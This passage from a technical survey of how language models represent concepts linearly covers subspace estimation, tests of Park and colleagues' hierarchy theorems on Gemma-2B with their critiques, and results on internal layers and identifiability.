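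ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹b.

Differences between class means are therefore combinations of the columns of ΣAᵀ, while the ideal probe's weight vectors are combinations of the rows of A. Suppose redness has a standard deviation of 1, shape has a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.9. The equation for redness has the normal vector (1, 0), but the class means of dark and pale red objects differ along (1, 9), 84 degrees from that normal. Multiplying the difference by Σ⁻¹ gives a multiple of (1, 0).

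*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves the related result that the direction representing a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction used to read it. The two must be closely aligned only if both vectors have lengths near 1. So mean differences are suitable as free directions, and probe weights as normal vectors. Appapogu and colleagues use a probe's singular vectors as free directions, which works best when Σ is close to a multiple of the identity.

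### The small-sample trap

In a d-dimensional space, any n points in general position, with n ≤ d, exactly satisfy d − n + 1 independent linear equations. After we subtract the mean, the n vectors add up to zero, so they span only n − 1 dimensions. The points have zero variance along the d − n + 1 independent directions orthogonal to that span, and each direction gives one equation. Any fifty words in a space of 2,048 dimensions therefore satisfy 1,999 equations.

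Comparing with the whole collection does not help, because the variance ratios of these equations are exactly zero. The equations fail only on new words. If the coordinates were independent standard normal variables, a fifty-first word's error in each equation would have a variance of 1.02. The word itself contributes 1, as much as if there were no equation, and the error in the mean, which is estimated from fifty words, contributes 1/50.

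Even when the number of examples, n, exceeds the number of dimensions, d, the variance in some directions can appear much smaller than it is. For purely random vectors with variance 1 in every direction, the *Marčenko–Pastur law* describes the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix when n and d are large. The smallest eigenvalue is about (1 − √(d/n))². With 2,048 dimensions and 8,192 examples, it is about 0.25, so the direction with the least sample variance appears to have a quarter of its true variance. With fewer than about 3,400 examples, some directions would have a sample variance below 0.05 by chance.

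If examples are scarce, we can first project the vectors onto a small number of principal components of the whole collection. With 50 words and 10 components, no equation holds merely because there are too few examples. But we can no longer find equations that involve the discarded directions.

The most important check is to test the equations on instances that were not used to fit them. We should measure how far aᵀx is from the fitted b, not just how much aᵀx varies, because the fitted b may also be wrong. Appapogu and colleagues had 3,000 vectors for animals, but these came from only 30 animals, with 100 sentences each. New sentences about lions would not show that an equation holds for tigers, so for each concept with categories they made ten splits. Five held out a whole category, such as birds, and five held out individual entities.

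Running the same procedure on shuffled labels shows what it finds when there is no concept to learn. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies this idea to probes by giving each word type a random label, training a second probe on these labels, and subtracting the second probe's held-out score from the real probe's. The difference, called *selectivity*, discounts what a probe can achieve by memorising a label for each word.

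For a single category, shuffling the membership labels is the same as drawing a random set of words of the same size. Fifty random words also satisfy 1,999 equations, so only the additional equations that mammals satisfy on held-out words count as evidence. Appapogu and colleagues included such a random category, with nouns such as "king", "door" and "bread". In their largest model, some real concepts scored lower on steering than the random category.

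### How many equations to keep

The estimated rank depends on the cut-off for the variance ratio. Suppose an estimator returns six candidate directions with these ratios:

| Direction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples used for fitting | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Held-out examples | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

A tolerance of 0.05 means accepting an equation if the instances spread at most 22 per cent as widely as the whole collection, since √0.05 is about 0.22. At this tolerance, the constraint rank is 4 on the fitted examples and 2 on the held-out ones. The ranks are 3 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.03, 4 and 3 with 0.2, and 5 and 5 with 0.7. The effective rank on the held-out examples, the sum of 1 − ρ, is about 3.6. An estimated rank therefore means little without the tolerance and the data used to check it.

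*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* estimates the directions in Llama-3-8B's activations that reflect which relation a prompt illustrates, such as country and capital. It computes the covariance between the activations at layer 30 and the target labels. It sets its tolerance explicitly, keeping the fewest singular vectors that account for 98 per cent of the squared singular values. The resulting subspace has 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096 in the full activation space. If each relation fixed all the coordinates in this subspace, the relation's constraint rank would be about 70, but a threshold of 90 or 99 per cent could have given a different number.

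The experiment also compares the learned subspace with others of the same dimension. Copying the activations' components in the learned subspace from a prompt about one relation to a prompt about another made the model follow the first relation in 58.8 per cent of cases. The figure was 2.3 per cent for a random subspace, 3.3 per cent for one estimated from an unrelated task, and 2.5 per cent with no intervention. These results support the choice of directions but do not show that exactly 73 are needed.

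The cut-off can instead be chosen by shuffling the labels. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied how three older language models represent quantities in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as the last digit of the answer. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity, using only values with at least 30 correctly solved problems. They then weighted the centred averages by the square root of each value's share of the problems and computed their singular values. They kept a direction if its singular value exceeded the 99th percentile from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels.

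At least one direction passed in 89 per cent of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. The median number of passing directions was 9, the mean 18.3 and the maximum 199. A digit has ten possible values, so its averages can span at most nine directions. The rank may therefore partly reflect how many different values the labels can take.

Unlike a tolerance, this test checks whether the averages differ more than chance would allow, so with enough data even a tiny difference passes. Kumar and colleagues also found structure outside their subspaces. For addition, the largest variance there was on average 6 to 8 times the noise level given by the Marčenko–Pastur law, and in one case 27 times. This structure may be unrelated to the quantity in question, because the activations encode many other things.

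### Judging an estimated subspace

Even with the right number of directions, an estimator may find the wrong ones. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed four criteria for judging a concept's subspace, based on the language model's own predictions instead of an additional classifier. The paper splits each vector into a component inside the subspace and one orthogonal to it. *Erasure* requires the orthogonal component to contain no information about the concept, and *encapsulation* requires the concept component to contain all of it. *Containment* requires the concept component to contain no other information about the next word, and *stability* requires the orthogonal component to preserve all of that other information.

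Correlations make erasure hard to measure. In one example from Guerner and colleagues, the model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Knowing which verb comes next is then enough to know the number, so erasing even the correct subspace for number seems to leave 0.88 bits of information about it. To avoid this problem, they combined the concept component of one vector with the orthogonal component of another, chosen independently. This breaks the correlation between the two parts, but it produces vectors that the model would never compute by itself.

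Guerner and colleagues applied the criteria to subspaces from LEACE, a method for removing a concept from a network's vectors. They tested GPT-2 and Llama 2, both now old, on grammatical concepts and opinions in restaurant reviews. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the average scores were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation and 0.77 for containment. They could not determine whether the scores fell short because correlations skewed LEACE's results or because the models encode some concepts non-linearly.

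Naowarat and colleagues apply similar criteria to models that do not generate text, so they train new probes instead. *Retention* is a probe's accuracy at predicting the concept from the estimated subspace, and *leakage* is its accuracy on what remains after removing that subspace. *Purity* is the error rate for predicting a second concept from the subspace, and *interference* is the error rate for predicting that second concept after the subspace is removed. A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference.

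The experiments use one set of data to estimate the subspace, a second to train the probes and a third to test them. They compare logistic probes, linear discriminant analysis and three estimators based on averages. The first of these three uses the span of the class means, the second uses the covariance between the vectors and the class labels, and the third, LEACE, whitens the vectors before computing this covariance. The experiments cover gender and profession in BERT's vectors for short biographies, and speech sounds (phones) and speakers in HuBERT, a speech model. Each table cell gives retention followed by leakage, in per cent.

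| Estimator | Gender | Profession | Phones | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 99.1 / 53.5 | 74.7 / 30.0 | 87.8 / 7.8 | 79.9 / 2.7 |
| Random directions | 60.3 / 99.1 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
| Logistic probe | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Class means | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
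| Covariance with labels | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |

The "best possible" retention is the accuracy on the full vectors, and the best possible leakage is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. A probe on fewer dimensions can slightly exceed the full-vector accuracy because it overfits less.

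For gender, every estimator except random directions has almost perfect retention, but their leakage ranges from 58 to 99 per cent. Someone who measured only retention would think they had all found the same subspace. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes gender redundantly and that a concept's subspace may not be unique. They warn against inferring a concept's structure from a single estimator.

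The difference between normal vectors and mean differences explains much of this pattern. LEACE has almost the same retention as discriminant analysis and almost the same leakage as the covariance method. Its projection is

P = W⁻¹UUᵀW,

where W is the whitening matrix and the columns of U are the singular vectors of the whitened covariance. The product Px depends on x only through UᵀWx, and the rows of UᵀW span the same space as the weight vectors of discriminant analysis. Removing the concept, by contrast, means subtracting Px, which eliminates the directions W⁻¹U. These span the differences between class means. LEACE thus reads the concept along one set of directions and removes it along another.

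An orthogonal projection has to use the same directions for both. In the redness and shape example, removing the normal vector (1, 0) leaves the class means 9 units apart in shape for every unit they differed in redness, so a new probe can still distinguish the classes.

The measured overlap between two concepts depends on which one is removed. Removing the one-dimensional LEACE subspace for gender barely affected predictions of profession, raising their error rate from 25.3 to 26.5 per cent. But removing the larger subspace for profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent.

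The speaker results are a version of the small-sample problem in which the sample consists of classes, here speakers. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from 40 speakers, and the probes had to distinguish 40 others. LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can do better than guessing on the vectors used to estimate the subspace. Leakage fell to the guessing level of 2.7 per cent when the subspace was estimated from the speakers the probes had to distinguish, but it was 54.4 per cent when the subspace was estimated from different speakers.

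Estimating a 40-dimensional subspace from 1,172 speakers improved retention to 60.9 per cent and leakage to 39.7 per cent. With 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, retention rose to 77.4 per cent and leakage fell to 6.9 per cent. However, a probe could also predict phones from this larger speaker subspace with an error of only 30.2 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent at 40 dimensions, so no rank in this range isolates the speaker from everything else.

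*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for estimating the directions that distinguish languages, such as English and Thai, in the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The data were 7,500 mathematics problems, each written in 11 languages so that the language varied while the content stayed the same. MEAN-SVD averages the activations for each language and finds the main directions in which the averages differ. It can find at most ten directions because there are only eleven averages. DIFFPCA subtracts from each activation the mean over all translations of the same problem, rescales the result to length 1 and applies PCA, which can return more than ten directions.

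To compare MEAN-SVD and DIFFPCA, Punglia and colleagues took the difference between the activations for two translations of a problem and computed the fraction of its squared length inside each subspace. At the layer where MEAN-SVD captured least, its ten directions captured 41.5 to 59.2 per cent on held-out problems, depending on the model, and ten from DIFFPCA captured 47.9 to 60.8 per cent. On a different set of problems, the ranges were 24.0 to 44.8 per cent for MEAN-SVD and 29.6 to 46.2 per cent for DIFFPCA. DIFFPCA consistently captured more, which is unsurprising because it works from differences within problems, the kind of difference this measure tests.

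Ordinary PCA on all the activations, without language labels, is a more telling comparison than random directions. On the second set of problems, it captured more than MEAN-SVD in two of the four models (26.5 against 24.0 per cent, and 34.6 against 32.8). Directions in which all activations vary strongly can capture part of almost any difference, just as flat directions can supply equations that hold for almost any category. Comparing only with random directions would have hidden this. In one model, 100 random directions captured 2.8 per cent, while DIFFPCA captured 47.9 per cent with ten directions, 56.5 with 20 and 74.0 with 100. There was no clear point at which to stop adding directions.

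Neither subspace contained all the information about language. Removing ten MEAN-SVD directions lowered the accuracy of a probe trained on the original activations to between 24 and 36 per cent in three of the models, where guessing gives about 9 per cent. But a new probe trained after the removal identified the language of held-out problems more than 99.7 per cent of the time in every setting, even when 100 DIFFPCA directions were removed. The original probe failed because it relied on the removed directions, while the new one could use small but consistent differences in the remaining directions.

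## Whether word categories in language models lie on hyperplanes

A language model has one unembedding vector per token. These vectors do not depend on context, so they are a convenient place to look for equations that define everyday categories. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the vectors for each category of words to lie on a hyperplane, and tests this on more than 900 categories.

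### What a perfect "animal" vector requires

Suppose we add a vector ℓ to a model's final context vector λ to make the model more likely to name an animal. Park and colleagues require that adding ℓ raise the probability of an animal word without changing the relative probabilities of narrower concepts, such as mammal and bird. If adding ℓ also favoured dogs over cats, ℓ would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

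Given that the next token is either "dog" or "cat", the log-odds of "dog" are λᵀ(γ("dog") − γ("cat")). Adding ℓ to λ changes them by ℓᵀ(γ("dog") − γ("cat")). This change must be zero, so "dog" and "cat" have the same inner product with ℓ. By the same argument, any two animal tokens have the same inner product with ℓ, as do any two non-animal tokens. Adding ℓ must raise the log-odds of an animal against a non-animal, so the inner product is higher for animals.

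Subtracting the same vector from every unembedding vector lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. We can therefore choose the origin so that the non-animals have the value zero. This gives the paper's Theorem 4:

ℓᵀg(y) = b for every animal token y, and ℓᵀg(y) = 0 for every other token,

where g(y) is the unembedding vector measured from the new origin and b is positive. Conversely, if these equations hold, adding ℓ multiplies the softmax weight of every animal token by eᵇ and leaves the other weights alone. All animals then gain in the same proportion.

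The theorem is about unembedding vectors, not the activations of sentences that mention animals. If a perfect animal vector exists, the animal tokens lie on one hyperplane and the rest of the vocabulary on a parallel one, so ℓᵀg(y)/b is an exact affine readout. No category had an exact readout in Quigley's tests of GloVe and word2vec. A perfect animal vector would be remarkable because there are far more equations to satisfy than unknowns. Gemma-2B, the small Google model in the main experiments, has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, which gives 256,000 equations in roughly 2,050 unknowns. Park and colleagues do not expect training to achieve this, but they expect ℓᵀg(y) to scatter around b for animal tokens and around 0 for the others, with a spread that is small compared with b.

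### Right angles in a hierarchy

Theorem 4 holds in any coordinates. The paper's other main theorem is about right angles, which the softmax objective does not determine.

In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues proposed to settle the matter by requiring concepts that can vary independently, such as English/French and male/female, to be orthogonal. They assumed that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. These conditions still leave d positive numbers free. For lack of a principle for choosing them, the paper sets them all to 1, which gives the whitened coordinates

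g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄),

where γ̄ is the mean and Cov(γ) the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors. In these coordinates the vocabulary has variance 1 in every direction, and the vector that steers a concept is parallel to the one that reads it.

The 2025 paper then scales each category's vector so that its inner product with the members equals its squared length. The equation for animals becomes ℓ_Aᵀg(y) = ‖ℓ_A‖², the form that Nguyen and colleagues used for their ideal hierarchy. This scaling makes ℓ_A the point on the hyperplane nearest to the origin.

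According to the hierarchy theorem, the animal vector ℓ_A is orthogonal to ℓ_M − ℓ_A, where ℓ_M is the vector for mammals. By Theorem 4, the inner product of ℓ_M − ℓ_A with a word's vector is zero for non-animals, one constant for animals that are not mammals, and a higher constant for mammals. Adding ℓ_M − ℓ_A moves probability from other animals to mammals, so it represents a contrast among animals. The animal vector must not affect any such contrast, which in these coordinates means the two vectors are orthogonal. By similar reasoning, ℓ_A is orthogonal to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors, and successive steps down the hierarchy are orthogonal to one another.

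Nesting alone says nothing about angles. Mammals satisfy both the animal equation and their own, but the two normal vectors could be almost parallel. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(ℓ_M − ℓ_A)ᵀg(y) = ‖ℓ_M‖² − ‖ℓ_A‖²,

and the theorem makes this row orthogonal to ℓ_A. A category several levels down therefore has one equation per level, with all the rows at right angles, like (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) in the toy example.

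This result is not as independent of Theorem 4 as it looks. The orthogonality condition is equivalent to ℓ_Aᵀℓ_M = ‖ℓ_A‖², so it holds exactly when the mammal vector satisfies the animal equation. If ℓ_M were the average of the mammal words, it would satisfy that equation automatically, because the average of points on a hyperplane also lies on the hyperplane. The same would be true of the average of any other set of animal words, such as those that begin with a vowel.

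### Tests on Gemma-2B

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet. A category contains every word anywhere below it in WordNet's hierarchy, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

Their estimator is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. Let μ be the mean and S the covariance matrix of a category's whitened vectors. The estimator chooses the direction u that maximises

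(uᵀμ)² / uᵀSu,

which is the direction of S⁻¹μ. Since the vocabulary has variance 1 in every direction, uᵀSu is the variance ratio of the category when u has length 1. The estimator therefore looks for a direction along which the category is far from the average token but varies little. To avoid the small-sample trap, Park and colleagues use a shrinkage estimate of S, which pulls it towards a multiple of the identity matrix.

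Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70 per cent of the category's words and computed ℓᵀg(y)/‖ℓ‖² for the other 30 per cent and for random words. Theorem 4 predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The mean for the words used in fitting is 1 by construction. The mean for the held-out words was also close to 1 in most categories, and the mean for random words was close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the mean for held-out members fell to about 0. The verb categories and a second model, Llama-3-8B, gave similar results.

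Held-out members therefore share a component with the words used for fitting, and this does not happen by chance. The test is somewhat easier than it sounds, though, because splitting by individual words can put "dog" in the fitting set and "Dogs" in the held-out set. A mean of 1 also does not show that the members have equal values, since half could be at 0.5 and half at 1.5.

### How equal the values are

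In another test, Park and colleagues added the difference between two category vectors, scaled to length 1, to the context vectors. They calculated the change in log-odds for every pair of words from the same two categories, and for every pair from two narrower categories within one of them. Each entry below gives the mean and standard deviation over all pairs.

| Vector added | Change for its own categories | Narrower categories | Change for these |
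|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The change for a pair is ℓᵀ(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) in every context. The table therefore directly measures how far apart the words lie along ℓ and involves no text generation.

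On average, adding the plant-to-animal vector multiplies the odds of an animal over a plant by about 170 and barely changes the odds of a reptile over a mammal, as Park and colleagues predicted. For individual reptile-mammal pairs, however, the standard deviation of 1.22 in log odds means that the odds of, say, a particular lizard over a particular dog typically rise or fall by a factor of about 3.4.

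This spread is moderate relative to the distance between the categories. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances, so the values of mammals and reptiles have a standard deviation of about 0.86, or 17 per cent of the distance between plants and animals. The corresponding figure for scientists and contestants is only 5 per cent.

An equation is informative about a category only if the category's members agree more closely than arbitrary words do. In whitened coordinates, the values of the whole vocabulary along a vector of length 1 have variance 1, so the difference between two random tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.41. For two words from the same category, it is almost as large for mammals and reptiles (1.22) and larger for crystals and foods (1.54). The ratio of variance within a category to variance across the vocabulary, averaged over the two categories in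 each pair, is 0.74 for mammals and reptiles, 1.19 for crystals and foods, and 0.65 for athletes and players. For the broader categories, it is between 0.45 and 0.69. None of these would qualify as an equation at the tolerance of 0.05 used in the earlier example, or even at 0.2.

Park and colleagues also used these same words to fit the vectors, so new words would probably scatter more. Three examples may not be typical of 957 categories, and a vector for a single category might give a smaller spread than a difference between two. Still, the categories in these examples are far apart, but their words don't lie close to a hyperplane. A threshold halfway between plants and animals would separate nearly all of them, but the animal words would scatter around their hyperplane only a little less than random tokens scatter around their own mean.

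The unequal values matter more when the added vector is longer, because the changes in log-odds grow in proportion to its length. With a vector five times as long, the factor of 3.4 becomes more than 400, and the animals with the highest values leave little probability for the others.

In later work, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), from the same group, treat similar side effects as a basic limitation of adding vectors. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* describes their attempt to turn verbs into their third-person forms in Gemma-3-4B, for example "maintain" into "maintains". As they lengthened the probe vector they added, much of the probability temporarily went to the unrelated token "to". They conclude that a flat geometry cannot capture the semantic structure of the space of context vectors. This weakens the original motivation for linear equations among unembedding vectors, which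 was that adding one fixed vector should change one concept and nothing else, but it does not rule out such equations.

### Random categories and untrained vectors

The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenged the geometric results in an earlier version of the paper. It applied the original code to "nonsense" categories of around a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Plots of these categories showed the same right angles as the plots of animals and mammals. Plots of animal categories also showed these right angles when random numbers replaced the trained unembedding vectors.

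The post's explanation is that whitening makes vectors as orthogonal to one another as possible. In its example, a vocabulary consists of the letters a to f, and the model has enough dimensions for whitening to make all six vectors perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If the whitened vectors are the six coordinate axes, then

ℓ_blegg = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/3 and ℓ_lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

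The inner product with ℓ_blegg is 1/3 for every blegg and 0 for every other letter. The squared length of ℓ_blegg is also 1/3. The difference ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg is (2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/3, which is orthogonal to ℓ_blegg. Both theorems therefore hold exactly here, even though the categories are meaningless.

A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its whitened vectors cannot all be orthogonal. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with cosines that typically differ from zero by about 0.02.

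The post makes a similar argument about polytopes. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as the polytope whose corners are their vectors. They prove that k alternatives form a simplex (a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can set their probabilities freely. The nonsense categories formed simplices too, which is unsurprising because a few points in a space of thousands of dimensions will form a simplex unless something forces them into a lower-dimensional flat set.

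The post also found that words for joy had values near zero along the vector for sadness, and it argues that semantic opposites should have negative values. Even if zero is a strange way to represent opposite emotions, the result agrees with the theory, because Theorem 4 predicts zero for every word outside a category, including its opposites.

A reader of the post also questioned what the plots could show. The animal direction is computed from words that include all the mammals, so mammals will score highly on both axes whether or not the categories make sense.

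The published version of the paper includes a control that addresses this problem. Using all the words, Park and colleagues found that the cosine between ℓ_M − ℓ_A and ℓ_A was close to 0, as were the corresponding cosines for other parents and children. They got the same result after shuffling the unembedding vectors, and they explain why. Suppose all words have random, nearly orthogonal vectors of squared length d, and a parent category has N words, n of which belong to the child. The parent's mean vector then has squared length d/N, and its inner product with the child's mean is n · d/(nN), which is also d/N. The difference between the two means is therefore orthogonal to the parent's mean simply because the child's words are a subset of the parent's.

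They drew 70 per cent of the words independently for each category, so that the sample for "animal" no longer contained every word in the sample for "mammal". The cosines stayed near 0 with real vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors, about ten times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions.

The size of the drop is consistent with the overlap between the samples. Only 70 per cent of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample. If the vectors are random, the other 30 per cent contribute nothing to the inner product, so it falls short by 30 per cent. For mean vectors, the cosine is then −0.3/√(r − 0.4), where r is the ratio of the parent's size to the child's. The cosine is −0.24 when the parent is twice as large and −0.16 when it is four times as large. Real mammal words missing from the animal sample must therefore score about as highly along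 the animal vector as those in it.

A category of unrelated words would fail this test, so high dimension and whitening do not fully explain the result. But the control shows much the same thing as the 70/30 split, which is that a category's vector also applies to members not used to fit it. It is not separate evidence for an orthogonal hierarchy.

In a second control, Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a randomly chosen category, which moved the cosine far from 0. This would have happened anyway, because if the child category's vector c and the random category's vector r are orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine between c − r and r is −1/√2, or about −0.71. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured −0.71 when they made the same comparison with unrelated concepts.

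The similarity between sibling categories, which share a parent, is better evidence of real structure. In Gemma, the vectors for siblings such as mammal and bird have clearly positive cosines. After shuffling, siblings are nearly orthogonal, although parents and children remain similar because they share words. Set inclusion and high dimension cannot explain why two categories with few or no words in common have similar vectors.

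The right angles also depend on the choice of coordinates. When Park and colleagues centred the unembedding vectors without whitening them, the cosines between parents and the steps from parents to their children were no longer near zero. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also supports using whitened coordinates. It reports that the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into a few active features, had no coherent meaning unless the unembedding vectors were whitened first.

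### An explanation from word co-occurrence

The sibling similarity could arise even if the model has no need to steer concepts separately. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. Using a copy of Wikipedia, they measured how much more often two words co-occur than their frequencies would predict. On average, this measure falls with the number of steps t between the words in the hierarchy, roughly as 1.967e^(−1.235t), from 0.57 for words one step apart to 0.17 for words two steps apart.

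They then constructed artificial 2,048-dimensional word vectors whose inner products approximate this formula, and applied Park and colleagues' estimator with independently drawn 70 per cent samples. The steps from parent to child were nearly orthogonal to the parent, as in Gemma-2B, but not when parents were assigned at random. Since these vectors did not come from a language model, near-orthogonality is not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

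The right angles were only approximate even in this noiseless model. The model also suggests that the inner products of a category's members with the category average should differ systematically. For an animal word, this inner product is roughly the formula's average value over the word's distances to all the animals, so a word with many close relatives in the hierarchy would have a higher value than one with few. If the same holds in a language model, better training would not make the values equal.

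Nava and Wyart derive a more specific prediction for trees in which every category has two children. The directions in which the word vectors vary most should separate the broadest branches first and finer ones later. In their example, the first direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They tested this on 15-word trees from WordNet, using up to 5,000 trees for each top category. With or without whitening, the leading directions in Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did after shuffling.

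### Internal layers

These results concern the output vocabulary, where each word is one token with one vector. In a model's middle layers, the vector for "dog" depends on the sentence, and a name such as "Babe Ruth" takes several tokens. Middle layers also aren't directly followed by a softmax, so the argument for Theorem 4 does not apply to them.

Nava and Wyart repeated their test on the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using isolated words as input. The activations still matched the prediction better than shuffled activations did, but much less closely than the unembedding vectors did.

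Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examined internal layers in more detail. For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they took the activation s at the last token of "Osaka" and approximated the model's later computation by an affine map Ws + β, which should produce the representation of "Japan". They computed W by averaging the model's derivatives over many examples, with a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and each domain. Applying an approximate inverse of the map to the representation of "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the original activation space.

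They judged the directions in two ways. *Accuracy* is how often a child's activation has its largest inner product with the correct parent's direction. *Causality* is how often replacing the true parent's direction with another parent's makes the model prefer that other parent, for example Germany instead of France for Paris. They fitted the maps on some branches of the hierarchy, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. They used only relations that the model already knew. The table gives accuracy followed by causality for Llama 3.1 8B.

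| Method | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the children | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Affine maps | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.57 |

The affine maps did best throughout, even though the linear classifier's training set included some of the test data. Middle layers therefore contain linear information about hierarchies, and the model uses some of it. But as with any probe, high accuracy does not show that the children of "Japan" in the hierarchy lie on a hyperplane.

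Some of the errors are also incompatible with nested subspaces. The method correctly classified dolphins as cetaceans but also classified them as fish instead of mammals, and it placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. If the cetacean subspace lay inside the mammal subspace, anything in the first would also be in the second. The maps for different levels are fitted separately, so their classifications can contradict each other.

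Accuracy and causality were highest when the inverse maps used about 150 to 250 directions, in models with 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. These directions together distinguish all the parents at one level of a domain, so their number is not the constraint rank of any one category. The directions also differ between domains. Maps fitted to one domain often still identified parents in another, but were much less effective at changing the model's answers there.

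The results also varied between models. On examples that all four models knew, Qwen3 14B had an accuracy of 0.58 to 0.90 but a causality of only 0.12 to 0.55. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind its answers may not be linear.

A model also has to represent the direction of the relation, such as that a dog is a kind of animal and not the reverse. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained linear probes on sentences that mention the two words in either order. The probes favoured the relation from the broader word to the narrower one, and often worked best at different layers for the two orders. In an exact system of nested subspaces, both orders would follow from the same inclusion.

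Shang and colleagues ran the broadest test of orthogonality across layers, using 25 image models and 19 language models. They represented each concept by the average of its examples in whitened coordinates. At every layer, the vector from a parent concept to a child concept was orthogonal to the parent's vector on average, while the child and parent vectors had a mean cosine of about 0.72.

If a parent's average includes its children's examples, that overlap could explain much of this, and the comparison with unrelated concepts does not rule it out. The comparison does provide evidence that siblings are similar. The difference vectors from an unrelated concept to two siblings had a mean cosine of 0.73, whereas the cosine would be 0.5 if the three concept vectors were mutually orthogonal and equal in length. Because the concept vectors are averages, these results do not show how widely individual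 dogs or mammals scatter around them.

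## When the equations can be recovered from data

More examples improve an estimate of a concept's equations only if the examples determine those equations. A statistical model is *identifiable* if any two versions of it that fit the same unlimited data must agree. Rajendran and colleagues require the versions to agree on the value of every atomic concept for every input, but allow them to differ in the order of the atoms and in each atom's scale and origin. They prove that a modest number of datasets filtered by concept is enough to guarantee this.

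### Why recovering every factor is expensive

Suppose photographs depend on d latent factors, including redness and size, and we want to recover them all. A single dataset isn't enough to identify them. If redness and size are independent and have standard normal distributions, rotating the pair by 30 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and standard normal. A different mixing function f can undo the rotation, so a model whose factors blend redness and size can produce exactly the same photographs as a model with a separate factor for each.

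*Causal representation learning*, which tries to recover the factors that generated the data, usually settles such cases with interventions. For example, changing the redness of every object shows which variable represents redness. But if each dataset changes only one factor, the learned variables can still mix any two factors that no dataset changes, so the number of datasets must grow in proportion to d. Photographs or texts might have thousands of factors.

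*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that changing several factors at once requires far fewer datasets. For any two factors, each must change in some dataset where the other does not. Four datasets form six pairs, so they are enough for six factors if each factor changes in a different pair. The number of datasets needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so thirteen are enough for 1,000 factors. However, the proof assumes that the observed data are a linear function of the factors, which is not true of photographs.

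Rajendran and colleagues allow f to be non-linear and reduce the number of datasets needed in another way, by not trying to recover most of the factors.

### The n + 2 theorem

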